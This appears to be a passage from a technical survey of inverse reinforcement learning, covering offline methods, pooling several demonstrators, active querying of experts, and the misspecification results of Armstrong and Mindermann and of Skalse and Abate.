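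Yue and colleagues set β according to how uncertain the model's predictions are. Several neural networks predict the next state along with a margin of error, and the largest margin is the measure of uncertainty. If it exceeds a threshold u on one of the expert's steps, β is negative and exactly cancels that step's weight. The method spreads the canceled weight evenly over all recorded steps whose uncertainty does not exceed u. Uncertain steps from the other data get no weight.

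Suppose the learner has 5,000 steps from the expert and 5,000 from other people, and the model's predictions are uncertain for 1,000 of each. The uncertain expert steps make up 20 percent of the behavior to imitate. CLARE moves their weight to the other 8,000 steps, half of which aren't the expert's, so 10 percent of the target comes from other people's behavior. If the other people's data outnumbered the expert's by 100 to 1, that share would be nearly 20 percent.

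The justification for these weights is a bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert. Let J be the discounted average reward per step, with rewards between −1 and 1, and let D be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For any policy π,

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E_model[ D(P, P̂) ] + 2D(x̂_π, x̃_E) + 2D(x̃_E, x_E)

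Here P̂ is the estimated dynamics, x̂_π is the policy's occupancy in the model, x̃_E is the occupancy in the expert's recordings, and x_E is the expert's true occupancy. Each occupancy is scaled to sum to 1. A good policy should therefore stay where the model is accurate and behave like the recorded expert. The last term is the error from having few recordings, which the learner can't reduce.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies the model error by 198. If the model's predictions are off by an average of 1 percentage point, the first term is 1.98, and the largest possible gap is 2. The bound shows which errors to avoid, but it gives a useful number only for an almost perfect model. It also doesn't involve the learned reward, so even a tight version wouldn't show whether that reward is right.

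Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs by simulated robots. Each learner received 10,000 steps, either all from the expert or split evenly between the expert and a robot acting at random.

| Simulated robot | Expert | CLARE, all expert data | Behavior cloning, all expert data | CLARE, half random data | Behavior cloning, half random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
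| Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 1,666 | 2,874 | 18 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 1,436 | 1,892 | 110 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 1,798 | 1,960 | −428 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 242 | 1,114 | −87 |

CLARE did much better than behavior cloning throughout, although it scored less than half as much as the expert on HalfCheetah. Yue and colleagues also tried maximum entropy IRL with an existing pessimistic planner. That combination scored close to zero on most tasks, so adding pessimism to the planning step wasn't enough. Lowering the threshold u, which makes CLARE more conservative, improved its performance in their published test, but they note that the effect varies by task.

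They also used the learned reward to train a new policy in the real simulator. Training was more stable than with the true reward, which they attribute to the learned reward penalizing risky states. This is useful for control, but if the learned reward penalizes states that the true reward doesn't, it is a less accurate description of what the expert wants.

### Penalizing an uncertain model

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, developed offline maximum-likelihood IRL (Offline ML-IRL), first published in 2023. It also estimates a dynamics model, but it keeps the reward and the pessimism separate. At the lower level, the learner finds the policy that maximizes

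E_model[ Σ γᵗ ( r(s, a) + U(s, a) + entropy of π in s ) ]

where U is a penalty, a negative number that is larger in size where the model is less certain. The entropy term makes the policy soft-optimal. At the upper level, the learner adjusts r to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible under that policy. To save time, it alternates between one policy update and one reward update.

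Zeng and colleagues prove that the data on dynamics need to cover only the state-action pairs the expert visits. The number of steps required is proportional to the number of those pairs times the number of states the expert visits, divided by the square of the allowed error. This greatly reduces the data needed if the expert visits only a small part of the state space. But the guarantee covers only the probability of the expert's actions in the states the expert visits, not the reward elsewhere.

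The reward by itself can be misleading away from the demonstrations, because the policy depends only on the sum r + U. Suppose the driver turns left on 99.3 percent of trips, the trip ends after the turn, and turning left is worth 0. Without the penalty U, the best-fitting reward for turning right is −5. If the model is uncertain about the right turn and U is −5 there, a reward of 0 fits equally well, because the penalty already accounts for the driver's choice. If someone later maps the road and removes the penalty, the learner will be indifferent between left and right.

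In the experiments, each method had 5,000 expert demonstrations. The dynamics model learned from one of three D4RL datasets. The "medium" data come from a partly trained robot, "medium-replay" from its training, and "medium-expert" from both that robot and the expert. The table gives each score as a percentage of the expert's.

| Method and data | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
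| Offline ML-IRL, medium | 70 | 63 | 74 |
| Offline ML-IRL, medium-replay | 87 | 76 | 74 |
| Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert | 95 | 92 | 78 |
| CLARE, medium-expert | 95 | 5 | 18 |
| Behavior cloning, expert data only | 80 | 37 | 43 |

As the theory predicts, Offline ML-IRL did best with the medium-expert data, which cover the expert's states best. On Hopper with the medium data, it did worse than behavior cloning.

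CLARE scored 623 on HalfCheetah and 959 on Walker2d in this comparison, far below the 4,889 and 3,613 reported in its own paper with equal amounts of expert and medium data. Zeng and colleagues explain that CLARE learns to match all the data together, so it fails to imitate the expert when most of the data come from elsewhere. CLARE moves weight away from uncertain expert steps, which supports this explanation, though a badly chosen threshold could have contributed. Either way, its results seem to depend heavily on the mixture of data.

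Zeng and colleagues also used the reward learned with the medium-expert data to label the steps in the medium-replay data. An offline learner that trained on those labels did about as well as one that ran the whole method on the medium-replay data. The reward was therefore useful on recordings that it hadn't been trained on, but the robot, the task and the dynamics were the same.

The later paper *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives Offline ML-IRL a harder test. It adds a random penalty for high speed to D4RL tasks, to represent rare but catastrophic failures, and uses risk-averse experts. Offline ML-IRL did worse than the paper's own method, which infers the whole distribution of returns. A learner's pessimism about what it doesn't know is no substitute for learning the expert's attitude to risk, because a risk-averse expert avoids gambles whose odds may be well known.

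### Conservative values without a model

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, applies pessimism to the Q values and does without a dynamics model. The method alternates between two steps. In the first, it fits Q values to the current reward with CQL, which adds the penalty

α · average of [ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)) − Q(s, a) ]

where the average is over recorded states s and actions a, and the sum is over all actions b. The penalty lowers the values of other actions relative to the recorded one. In the second step, the method sets the reward to whatever would produce those values, by fitting r(s, a) to Q(s, a) − γ log Σ exp(Q(s′, b)), where s′ is the recorded next state.

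For a soft-optimal agent, the expression in brackets is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded action. The conservative penalty is therefore the usual training objective of behavior cloning. It favors whatever actions are in the dataset, including any by bad drivers. It lowers the values of untried actions only in recorded states, so the value of any other state depends on how the network extrapolates.

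Park proves that the method converges to a reward under which the expert is optimal. One of the proof's assumptions is that the demonstrations uniquely determine the best reward parameters, which they usually don't when they cover only part of the state space.

The experiments used the same four simulated robots as CLARE's, with either 1 or 10 expert trajectories. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML did better than behavior cloning and two other imitation methods on three of the robots, but ValueDICE did slightly better on HalfCheetah. With 10 trajectories, BiCQL-ML matched or beat the others. Park published the results as learning curves and didn't compare BiCQL-ML with CLARE or Offline ML-IRL, so it's hard to say whether conservative values work better than a penalty on an uncertain model.

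Park scored each reward by training a new policy on it in the simulator. This tests whether the reward can produce good behavior when the learner is free to explore, which is more demanding than testing a policy learned from the recordings. But it doesn't compare the reward with the true reward in states that a good policy avoids.

### What a high return can hide

These benchmarks score a robot only on the path it takes. If its policy keeps it upright and running, the learned reward for lying on its back has no effect on the score. A learned reward that is high on the expert's states and low everywhere else could therefore lead to a nearly perfect score on D4RL. That kind of reward left the point stuck between the arms of the X when Szot and colleagues moved its starting position.

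The evidence for the two approaches comes from different tests. Szot and colleagues changed the starting positions and goals but let the learner practice for millions of steps. Yue, Zeng and their colleagues allowed no practice during learning but kept the task the same. Neither result shows which approach would do better for a learner that must start somewhere new and can't practice there.

### What pessimism costs

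Suppose a familiar route has a value of −6, and a learned reward gives an unfamiliar road a value of −3. If the estimate is right, a pessimistic learner that avoids the road loses 3 on every trip. If the road floods and its true value is −50, the pessimistic learner saves 44. Avoiding the road is better if the chance of flooding is above about 6 percent, but the learner can't determine that chance from recordings of the familiar route.

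The expert's absence from a road is sometimes evidence about that road. If the driver passes a turn 250 times a year and never takes it, there is probably something wrong with it, at least as a way to the depot. But we can learn almost nothing from the driver's absence about a street that is across the river and not on the way to anything.

The uncertainty measures in CLARE and Offline ML-IRL don't make this distinction because they depend on how well the model can predict what happens on a road. They penalize the rejected turn and the distant street alike if both are missing from the data. If other drivers' logs cover both roads well, both penalties become small, and the learner has to infer from the expert's choices alone that the turn is bad. A penalty can instead depend on whether any demonstrator visits a place, but that requires several demonstrators.

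PIRLO, the reward-checking algorithm from Lazzati and colleagues, can report that the data don't settle whether a reward fits. The methods here are also cautious, but they assign a low reward or value where data are lacking, and a planner can't distinguish this from real evidence that the expert dislikes a state.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) analyzes learners that have only an optimal expert's recordings, and offers a way to measure how far they can safely depart from the expert. Let C be the largest ratio between how often a policy the learner might choose visits a state and how often the expert does. For one such algorithm, the paper proves that a certain number of recordings is enough, and that number grows with C⁴. If the expert goes through B on one trip in 1,000 and the learner might go there every time, C is at least 1,000 and C⁴ is at least a trillion. If the expert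 never goes there, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. A pessimistic learner keeps C small by staying on the expert's routes. Having an expert who explores more widely also reduces C, whichever learner is used.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be the wrong approach if the learner can't act as the expert does and has to reach the same goal by a different path. For example, if roadworks close the middle lane in Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator, a learner that gives the same low value to everything outside the demonstrations has no reason to choose another lane over the grass.

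## Can other demonstrators, queries or exploration fill the gaps?

A commuter's log contains nothing about the streets across the river, but other people drive there every day. IRLO and Offline ML-IRL use other people's logs only to learn where the roads lead. Those logs can also help a learner infer what the commuter wants if we assume something about how the drivers' preferences are related, for example that they want different mixtures of the same few things, or that they all want the same thing and differ only in skill. If the commuter is still available, the learner can also explore the streets across the river and ask the commuter about them.

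### Many agents, a few common patterns

Tran and colleagues study agents who act in the same environment but have different rewards. In one of their examples, a city closes a train line. Commuters differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, so they will reroute differently. A planner has to predict the new routes even though each commuter has used only part of the network.

The method assumes that every agent is soft-optimal. For agent i, it works with the log-odds of each action a against a fixed reference action a₀:

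θᵢ(s, a) = log( πᵢ(a | s) / πᵢ(a₀ | s) )

The central assumption is that these log-odds combine k common patterns:

θᵢ(s, a) = wᵢ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wᵢₖφₖ(s, a)

All agents share the patterns φ₁ to φₖ, but each agent has its own weights. The learner has to infer both from the recorded actions. Because the patterns are shared, a table of log-odds with one row per agent has rank at most k, which is why Tran and colleagues call the method low-rank.

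Suppose there is one pattern and two drivers, a commuter and a courier. The courier's log-odds of turning left rather than right are 2 at a junction near the commuter's home and −1 at a junction across the river. The commuter's log-odds are 1 at the home junction, and nobody has recorded the commuter across the river. With a single pattern, the commuter's row of the table must be a multiple of the courier's. The home junction gives a multiple of ½, so the commuter's log-odds across the river are −0.5, or about a 38 percent chance of turning left. Tran and colleagues give a similar example, with two agents, two states and one missing combination, and prove that their method recovers both agents' rewards as recordings accumulate.

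With two patterns, the learner needs recordings from across the river of at least two drivers who mix the patterns differently, because the courier's choices there give only one equation for two unknowns.

The general coverage condition is that any plausible error in the completed table must change at least one entry with recordings. This requires the weights of the agents who visit each state to together span the k patterns, so that no pattern or mixture of patterns is missing from all of their weights. Each agent must also visit enough different states to determine its weights.

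The condition can fail for the very preferences that keep people away from a place. If everyone who fears bridges avoids them, the drivers recorded on bridges all have zero weight on that pattern, so their behavior there can't show how the fear would affect anyone else.

### From shared patterns to separate rewards

The learner turns the recordings into rewards in three stages:

1. **Classification.** Fit the patterns and all the agents' weights together, so that the recorded actions are as probable as possible. A penalty on large values discourages unnecessary patterns.
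2. **Regression.** For each pattern, run the repeated regressions of van der Laan and colleagues, which convert log-probabilities into a reward. This gives k basis rewards.
3. **Combination.** Add up the basis rewards with each agent's own weights to get that agent's reward.

The regressions take most of the running time, and their number depends on k rather than the number of agents. When Tran and colleagues increased the number of agents from 8 to 128, the running time grew only by a factor of about 1.8.

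This saving requires a shortcut, which omits the term that must be subtracted to convert log-odds into log-probabilities. That term differs by agent and state and isn't a weighted sum of the patterns. In 12 comparisons, the exact calculation recovered rewards better in five and the shortcut in five, with no clear difference in the other two. The theoretical guarantee covers the exact calculation with a finite number of states and known dynamics, but the main experiments use the shortcut.

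### Which recordings matter?

Pooling could help simply because it provides more data. Tran and colleagues tested whether it also matters who visits a state by deleting recordings and refitting the model. At some states, they deleted recordings of the agents who contributed most to the best-covered mixture of patterns. At control states, they deleted the same number of recordings without choosing agents by their patterns, and at a third group of states they deleted nothing.

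The error in the targeted mixture grew steadily with the number of deletions. The extra error, compared with the control states, hardly affected the other mixtures. A few recordings of drivers who differ can therefore be more useful than a hundred recordings of similar drivers.

The main experiments used three simulated domains: driving on a highway, collecting colored objects in a maze of four rooms, and choosing items from a recommender system whose users tire of a topic after enough clicks. The agents' rewards were different mixtures of four features, which the learner couldn't see. For 128 agents, the table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards at states that the agent being evaluated had never visited but another agent had. "Separate fits" applies the method of van der Laan and colleagues to each agent alone, and "four clusters" sorts the agents into four groups and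 learns one reward per group.

| Domain | Low-rank, 500 decisions per agent | Separate fits, 500 | Four clusters, 500 | Low-rank, 100 decisions per agent | Separate fits, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.84 | −0.10 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Recommender | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

With 500 decisions per agent, pooling improved on separate fits most in the recommender, where users' habits kept them in a small part of the state space. With 100 decisions, the improvement was largest on the highway. The highway improvement was much smaller with 500 decisions because the drivers' own recordings then covered more situations. The result for the four rooms is modest, since a correlation of 0.53 means that the learned reward accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation in the true reward.

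Adding agents did little for accuracy, since the low-rank scores were about the same with 8 agents as with 128. But it did help with agents who arrived later. When the learner kept its patterns fixed and estimated only the new agents' weights, patterns from 128 agents gave a correlation about 0.15 higher than patterns from 8.

Tran and colleagues set the number of patterns to four, the same as the number of reward features. A designer with real data wouldn't know this number, but the choice doesn't seem critical, since accuracy fell gradually with too few patterns and extra patterns did no harm.

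### A test that sends agents somewhere new

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly scored a robot on its usual path. Tran and colleagues instead changed the recommender so that it showed each user's favorite topic less often, which pushed users into states they had rarely or never visited. They used the learned reward to plan a new policy for each user and compared its return with the best possible return. The state space was small enough for exact planning, so the planner added no errors.

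The low-rank method's return stayed flat as the share of time spent in states the user had never visited increased. It changed by +2.6 percentage points for each additional 0.1 in that share, with a 95 percent interval from −3.2 to 8.3. Separate fits lost 17.6 points per 0.1, and IQ-Learn, which learns Q values directly from demonstrations, lost 17.1. IQ-Learn and behavior cloning were competitive when the recommender was unchanged.

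This is good evidence that other agents' data can help infer a reward in states one agent never visited, but it comes from a single domain. In the other two domains, plausible changes to the dynamics didn't move the agents far enough from familiar states for a clean test.

All the data were synthetic, and the simulated agents shared four features, but real commuters may not. The method also requires a normalization that holds for every agent, such as the same average reward across actions in each state. Since at least one agent had visited every test state, the results don't extend to a street that nobody drives on.

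### What a worse driver can reveal

Demonstrators who share the expert's goal but are less skilled provide a different kind of evidence. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) give the example of a racing company that employs professionals, test drivers and beginners. They assume that the designer has recordings of an optimal expert and several worse ones, and knows an upper limit ξ on how much value each worse expert loses.

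In the earlier junction example, an expert turns left to A, worth 1, instead of right to B, which is worth 0 and has roads to C and D. The expert's choice implies that C and D are worth at most 1 each but sets no lower limit. An amateur's mistake can provide one for C. If the amateur turns right, drives to C and loses at most 0.3 per trip compared with the expert, then C must be worth at least 0.7.

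The general result has the same form. Let ζ(s, a) be the value lost by taking action a in state s and then following the optimal expert. If a worse expert takes that action with probability p whenever it is in s, then

ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ / p

and the limit is tighter if the worse expert keeps returning to s. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, ζ could otherwise be as high as 100. A worse expert who always takes the action and loses at most 5 in total lowers the limit to 5. One who takes it 10 percent of the time lowers it only to 50.

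These limits apply only to actions that a worse expert takes and the optimal expert doesn't. An apprentice who copies the optimal expert exactly therefore adds no information, and a driver so bad that ξ is 100 or more adds none either. The most informative demonstrators act very differently from the optimal expert but do nearly as well.

Using worse experts takes more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed from each worse expert can grow as that expert's rarest actions become less likely. They also assume that the learner can observe every expert in any state it chooses. Their results therefore show how informative a worse expert's actions are, but not how to record those actions in remote parts of the state space.

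### Learning when no one gets everything right

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires no optimal expert. The designer specifies a maximum loss for each demonstrator, and a reward function is feasible if no demonstrator's loss under it exceeds that demonstrator's maximum. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible reward functions but never enlarge it.

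To see when the set of feasible rewards shrinks, consider a reward that is equal for all n state-action pairs recorded so far and zero everywhere else. It fits all the existing demonstrators perfectly, as does the reward from the previous section that is high on the demonstrated paths and low elsewhere. A new demonstrator who spends a share α of the time on new pairs loses α/n under this equal reward. If the declared limit on the new demonstrator's loss is below α/n, the reward is no longer feasible. With 200 pairs covered and half of the new demonstrator's time spent elsewhere, the limit has to be below 0.0025. This limit is less strict than it looks, because Kim and colleagues scale rewards to sum to 1 over all pairs, so individual rewards are small too.

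Several partly competent demonstrators can together reveal a behavior that none of them shows. For example, suppose a trip has two forks, and the right choice at each is worth 1 more than the wrong one. One driver gets only the first fork right and another gets only the second right, so each loses 1 per trip, and the designer specifies that neither loses more than 1. A method that fits the pooled recordings finds an even split at each fork and infers that the choice doesn't matter.

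Kim and colleagues instead choose a feasible reward that maximizes the demonstrators' average advantage over a poor baseline policy. If the baseline gets both forks wrong, the chosen reward makes the right choice worth 1 at each fork. A planner using this reward gets both forks right.

The result depends heavily on this selection rule. The limits alone also allow a reward under which the right choice at the first fork is 1 worse than the wrong one and the second fork doesn't matter. Kim and colleagues prove that wide coverage can rule out every badly wrong reward, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. But this requires each such reward to push some demonstrator over a limit that was already almost tight, and a designer can't check this without knowing the optimal behavior.

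They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew only one portal. They scored each learned reward by how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under that reward, so zero is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score improved from 0.389 to 0.043. Maximum entropy IRL's score barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treats common behavior as a sign of what is good, and most demonstrators ignore any given portal.

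### The language-model experiment

Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The task was to answer an arithmetic question by writing a chain of one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers trained the model to score responses, then tested whether it scored a fully correct response higher than one with a single wrong tool name.

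It did so 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

The demonstrators' mistakes were unusually easy to identify in this setup because the baseline responses also contained "unknown" in place of every tool, so the demonstrators differed from the baseline only where they were right. Human demonstrators make mistakes that look like reasonable choices, and these can't be identified by comparison with a baseline. Kim and colleagues also had to supply the limits on each demonstrator's loss. They suggest that designers who don't know these limits start with loose values and tighten them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

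### A penalty for places that nobody goes

Even with many demonstrators, the feasible set usually contains rewards that make unvisited places look attractive. Kim and colleagues suggest an optional penalty, which requires

V(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ≥ δ

for every state-action pair that no demonstrator visits. Here V(s) is at least the best value available from s, and the condition makes each unvisited action fall short of it by δ or more. If a policy spends a share m of its time on such pairs, it must then lose at least δm − ε, where ε is the smallest limit declared for any demonstrator. With δ at 0.1, half the time spent on unvisited pairs and ε at 0.02, the loss is at least 0.03.

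Unlike the uncertainty penalties in CLARE and Offline ML-IRL, this penalty depends on where the demonstrators go, so it can mislead the learner when they all overlook the same option. In the grid with portals, a shortcut that no demonstrator knows about would count as a bad action, and a large enough δ would exclude the true reward. The published grid and language-model experiments don't include this penalty in their objectives, so they don't show how well it works.

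Comparing demonstrators directly can also shrink the set. An upper limit on the amateur's loss gave C a minimum value but couldn't rank it against D. If another amateur drives to D, and we know that the one who drives to C does better by at least 0.1, then C must be worth at least 0.1 more than D. Kim and colleagues include such comparisons as additional linear constraints, but someone has to know which demonstrator did better and by how much.

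### Choosing where to look

If the expert is available to answer questions, the learner can collect the missing actions directly. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) study a learner that starts without knowing the dynamics or the expert's policy. It explores the environment and sees what the expert would do in each state it reaches.

The expert's advice can mislead a learner that doesn't know the environment's dynamics. In one example, four paths lead to different objects. The expert prefers the treasure to a carrot but may still recommend another path because the treasure is very hard to reach. The learner can interpret the recommendation only after exploring the paths.

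Their algorithm, AceIRL, repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how uncertain the reward is for each action, state and time step. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of visits.
2. Find the exploration policy that should reduce the remaining uncertainty the most, considering only policies that could still turn out to be optimal.
3. Follow that policy for a number of runs, and record the next states and the expert's actions.

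The learner stops when its bound on the remaining error is small enough. Lindner and colleagues prove that this takes at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples, for runs of H steps, S states, A actions and an error of ε. Their bound for a learner that can jump to any state is of the same order.

In practice, getting to the right states took many samples. In the four-path environment, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to reach a fixed level of performance, random exploration needed 17,800, and a learner that could jump to any state needed 1,900. In another environment, made of two chains of states, AceIRL needed 11,600 samples and random exploration 23,600. On three simpler tasks, AceIRL had little or no advantage.

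The choice in step 2 also matters. A simpler version, which went wherever the current uncertainty was highest, needed 24,200 samples in the four-path environment, more than random exploration. The full version solves a convex optimization problem in every round and keeps a separate count for every state, so it isn't practical for a road map of the world. Lindner and colleagues leave large and continuous state spaces to future work.

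### When does asking help more than watching?

Querying an expert has a longer history in imitation learning. In DAgger, introduced in 2011, the learner acts and the expert labels the states it reaches, which addresses the covariate shift that harms behavior cloning. But *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that casts doubt on the usual explanation. The apparent advantage of querying over behavior cloning disappears if the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately.

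The newer paper finds an advantage when the learner can represent the expert's Q values but not the expert's policy. The Q values can be much simpler. For example, if many roads are equally good and the expert picks among them by habit, the Q values are the same for all of those roads, while a copy of the policy must reproduce every habit.

The paper's algorithm, OVI, learns a policy for one time step at a time:

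1. Run the policy learned for the earlier steps, and ask the expert what to do in the states where it ends up.
2. From a set of candidate value functions, pick the one under which the expert's answers beat the learner's current choices by the most.
3. Make the actions that this function rates highly more likely, then return to step 2.

After enough repetitions, the average of these policies becomes the policy for that time step.

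The number of questions OVI needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions and doesn't depend on the number of states. The paper describes problems with two-step trips and two candidate functions in which any learner that has only recordings needs a number of them proportional to the number of states divided by the allowed error. On the same problems, OVI succeeds after one question in a state that the expert never visits.

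For problems like these, a little exploration by the expert should be as useful as a query, because an expert who occasionally strayed into an informative state could provide the same evidence in an ordinary demonstration. But the exploration would have to reach those states, and small variations in the expert's usual behavior may never do so.

Asking questions can't always make up for what a learner doesn't know. The paper also considers a learner that knows the true reward but not the dynamics or the expert's Q values. Even with questions and two-step trips, this learner may need a number of rounds proportional to the number of states, because it knows which states are good but has to find out, state by state, which actions lead to them.

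In experiments on four simulated control tasks, the expert was a neural network with 64 units per layer, and the learners were networks with between 2 and 64 units per layer. Behavior cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units but got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well at the smallest size.

OVI can earn the expert's return without behaving like the expert. In a separate synthetic test, its return approached the expert's while the distance between their trajectory distributions stayed constant. This is enough if the learner only has to do the task well. AceIRL has a similar focus. It evaluates a reward by the policy it produces from the usual starting state, and it puts little effort into states that good policies avoid. To find out how the driver at the junction ranks C and D, the designer would have to send the learner to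 B and ask there, even though no good trip passes through B.

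## What goes wrong when inferred preferences are applied to situations no one demonstrated?

Economists infer preferences to predict how people would respond to policies that no one has tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, long one of the highest in the world. The tax had varied too little for researchers to estimate the effect of a lower one directly from past data. Gillingham and colleagues instead inferred car buyers' preferences from the choices they made under the high tax, then used those preferences to simulate other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline made most Danes better off, raised more revenue from cars and reduced carbon emissions.

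An AI system that acts for someone in unfamiliar circumstances relies on the same kind of inference. If the person made mistakes in familiar circumstances, the system may treat those mistakes as preferences and act on them elsewhere.

### Is it a preference or a mistake?

Suppose a driver always crosses the river by the tunnel instead of the bridge. Several explanations fit every recorded trip. The obvious one is that the driver prefers the tunnel, but the driver might also prefer the bridge and choose badly every time, or have no preference and take the tunnel out of habit. A system that plans the driver's trips in another city would choose tunnels if it accepted the first explanation, and bridges if it accepted the second.

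*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that any policy is compatible with any reward function. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies and so includes all of the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the person's policy. Every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

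This ambiguity may persist however many environments the learner observes, unlike the ambiguity that remains with an optimal expert. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already has the person's action for every state, so further recordings would add no information.

They also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the learner does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. In the river example, suppose one crossing is worth 1 and the other −1. A learner that always picks the tunnel loses 2 if the driver prefers the bridge. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

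It seems natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any pair that fits can generate the person's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of these pairs:

- a planner that always produces this policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
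- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else

These pairs are therefore about as simple as possible, though none plausibly describes a person. Simplicity also can't distinguish a plausible description from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function makes the program only slightly longer and leaves the behavior the same.

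A realistic description is probably longer because it has to specify each bias in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The claim that a realistic description is longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the simple pairs, but only for programming languages in which the conversions above are short. Someone could design a language in which the right description is the shortest program, but they would have to know that description first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't seem to solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the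 three pairs above, but not a combination that uses one pair in some states and another in the rest.

IRL can still be useful, because practical methods assume from the start that the person is optimal or nearly so instead of searching through all possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that they can't be derived from observed behavior. People make similar assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree about who has made a mistake.

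It might help to know how a person reaches a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and Bob is betting with great confidence. If Alice wants money, she may calculate from the cards that she will probably win, and call. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she may conclude from his confidence that he has the better hand, and also call. But to tell these two calculations apart in a real person, we would have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents the other player's behavior.

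### How accurate must the model of the person be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the usual assumptions are robust to. They too assume that the learner knows the person's complete policy, so the errors they study add to any that missing states cause.

A learner that assumes the person is optimal has no guarantee if the person is even slightly suboptimal. Assuming Boltzmann rationality, the soft-optimal model with parameter β, is more robust. The inferred reward then has the same optimal policies as the true one if the person takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. Suppose a driver takes the better of two turns on 60 percent of trips, while the model would predict 90 percent. The learner still identifies the better turn but underestimates how much better it is.

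When circumstances change, the best route may no longer be available, so the learner needs a correct ranking of all policies to choose the next best route. With the Boltzmann model, the learner can still infer this ranking if β is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. The version of maximum entropy IRL designed for random dynamics likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness.

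None of these models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the resulting error in the reward with a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the learner's discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, there is no guaranteed bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards.

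Because of reward shaping, a small error in the assumed discount factor can reverse an inferred preference. Suppose a driver can go straight to the depot or stop at a café first, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Now suppose we add 900 to the reward for going to the café and subtract 1,000 from the reward for continuing to the depot. The later loss counts as 900, so the changes cancel and the learner can't distinguish the new reward function from the old one. If the driver's discount factor is really 0.91, the loss counts as 910 and the café stop is worth 10 less than before. A stop that was worth 5 more than driving straight to the depot is now worth 5 less.

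Reversing a preference worth 5 in this example requires changes of about 1,000. If the designer knows that every reward lies between −10 and 10, the same method can change the value of the stop by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the designer must be sure that the restricted set includes the true reward.

Small errors in the observed behavior can also reverse an inferred preference. When β is 1, a driver who values the tunnel 0.01 more than the bridge takes the tunnel on 50.25 percent of trips, and a driver who values the bridge 0.01 more takes the tunnel on 49.75 percent. An error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse these two preferences, which Skalse and Abate treat as the largest possible distance apart. But a system that acts on the wrong one loses only 0.01 per trip, so the distance greatly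 overstates how much the reversal matters.

### What happens when the dynamics change?

Even a perfect model of the person doesn't guarantee that a reward will work under new dynamics. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either of the two diagonals.

Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of the three landings. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behavior on the slippery grid. If the grid stops being slippery and every move goes straight, moving right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

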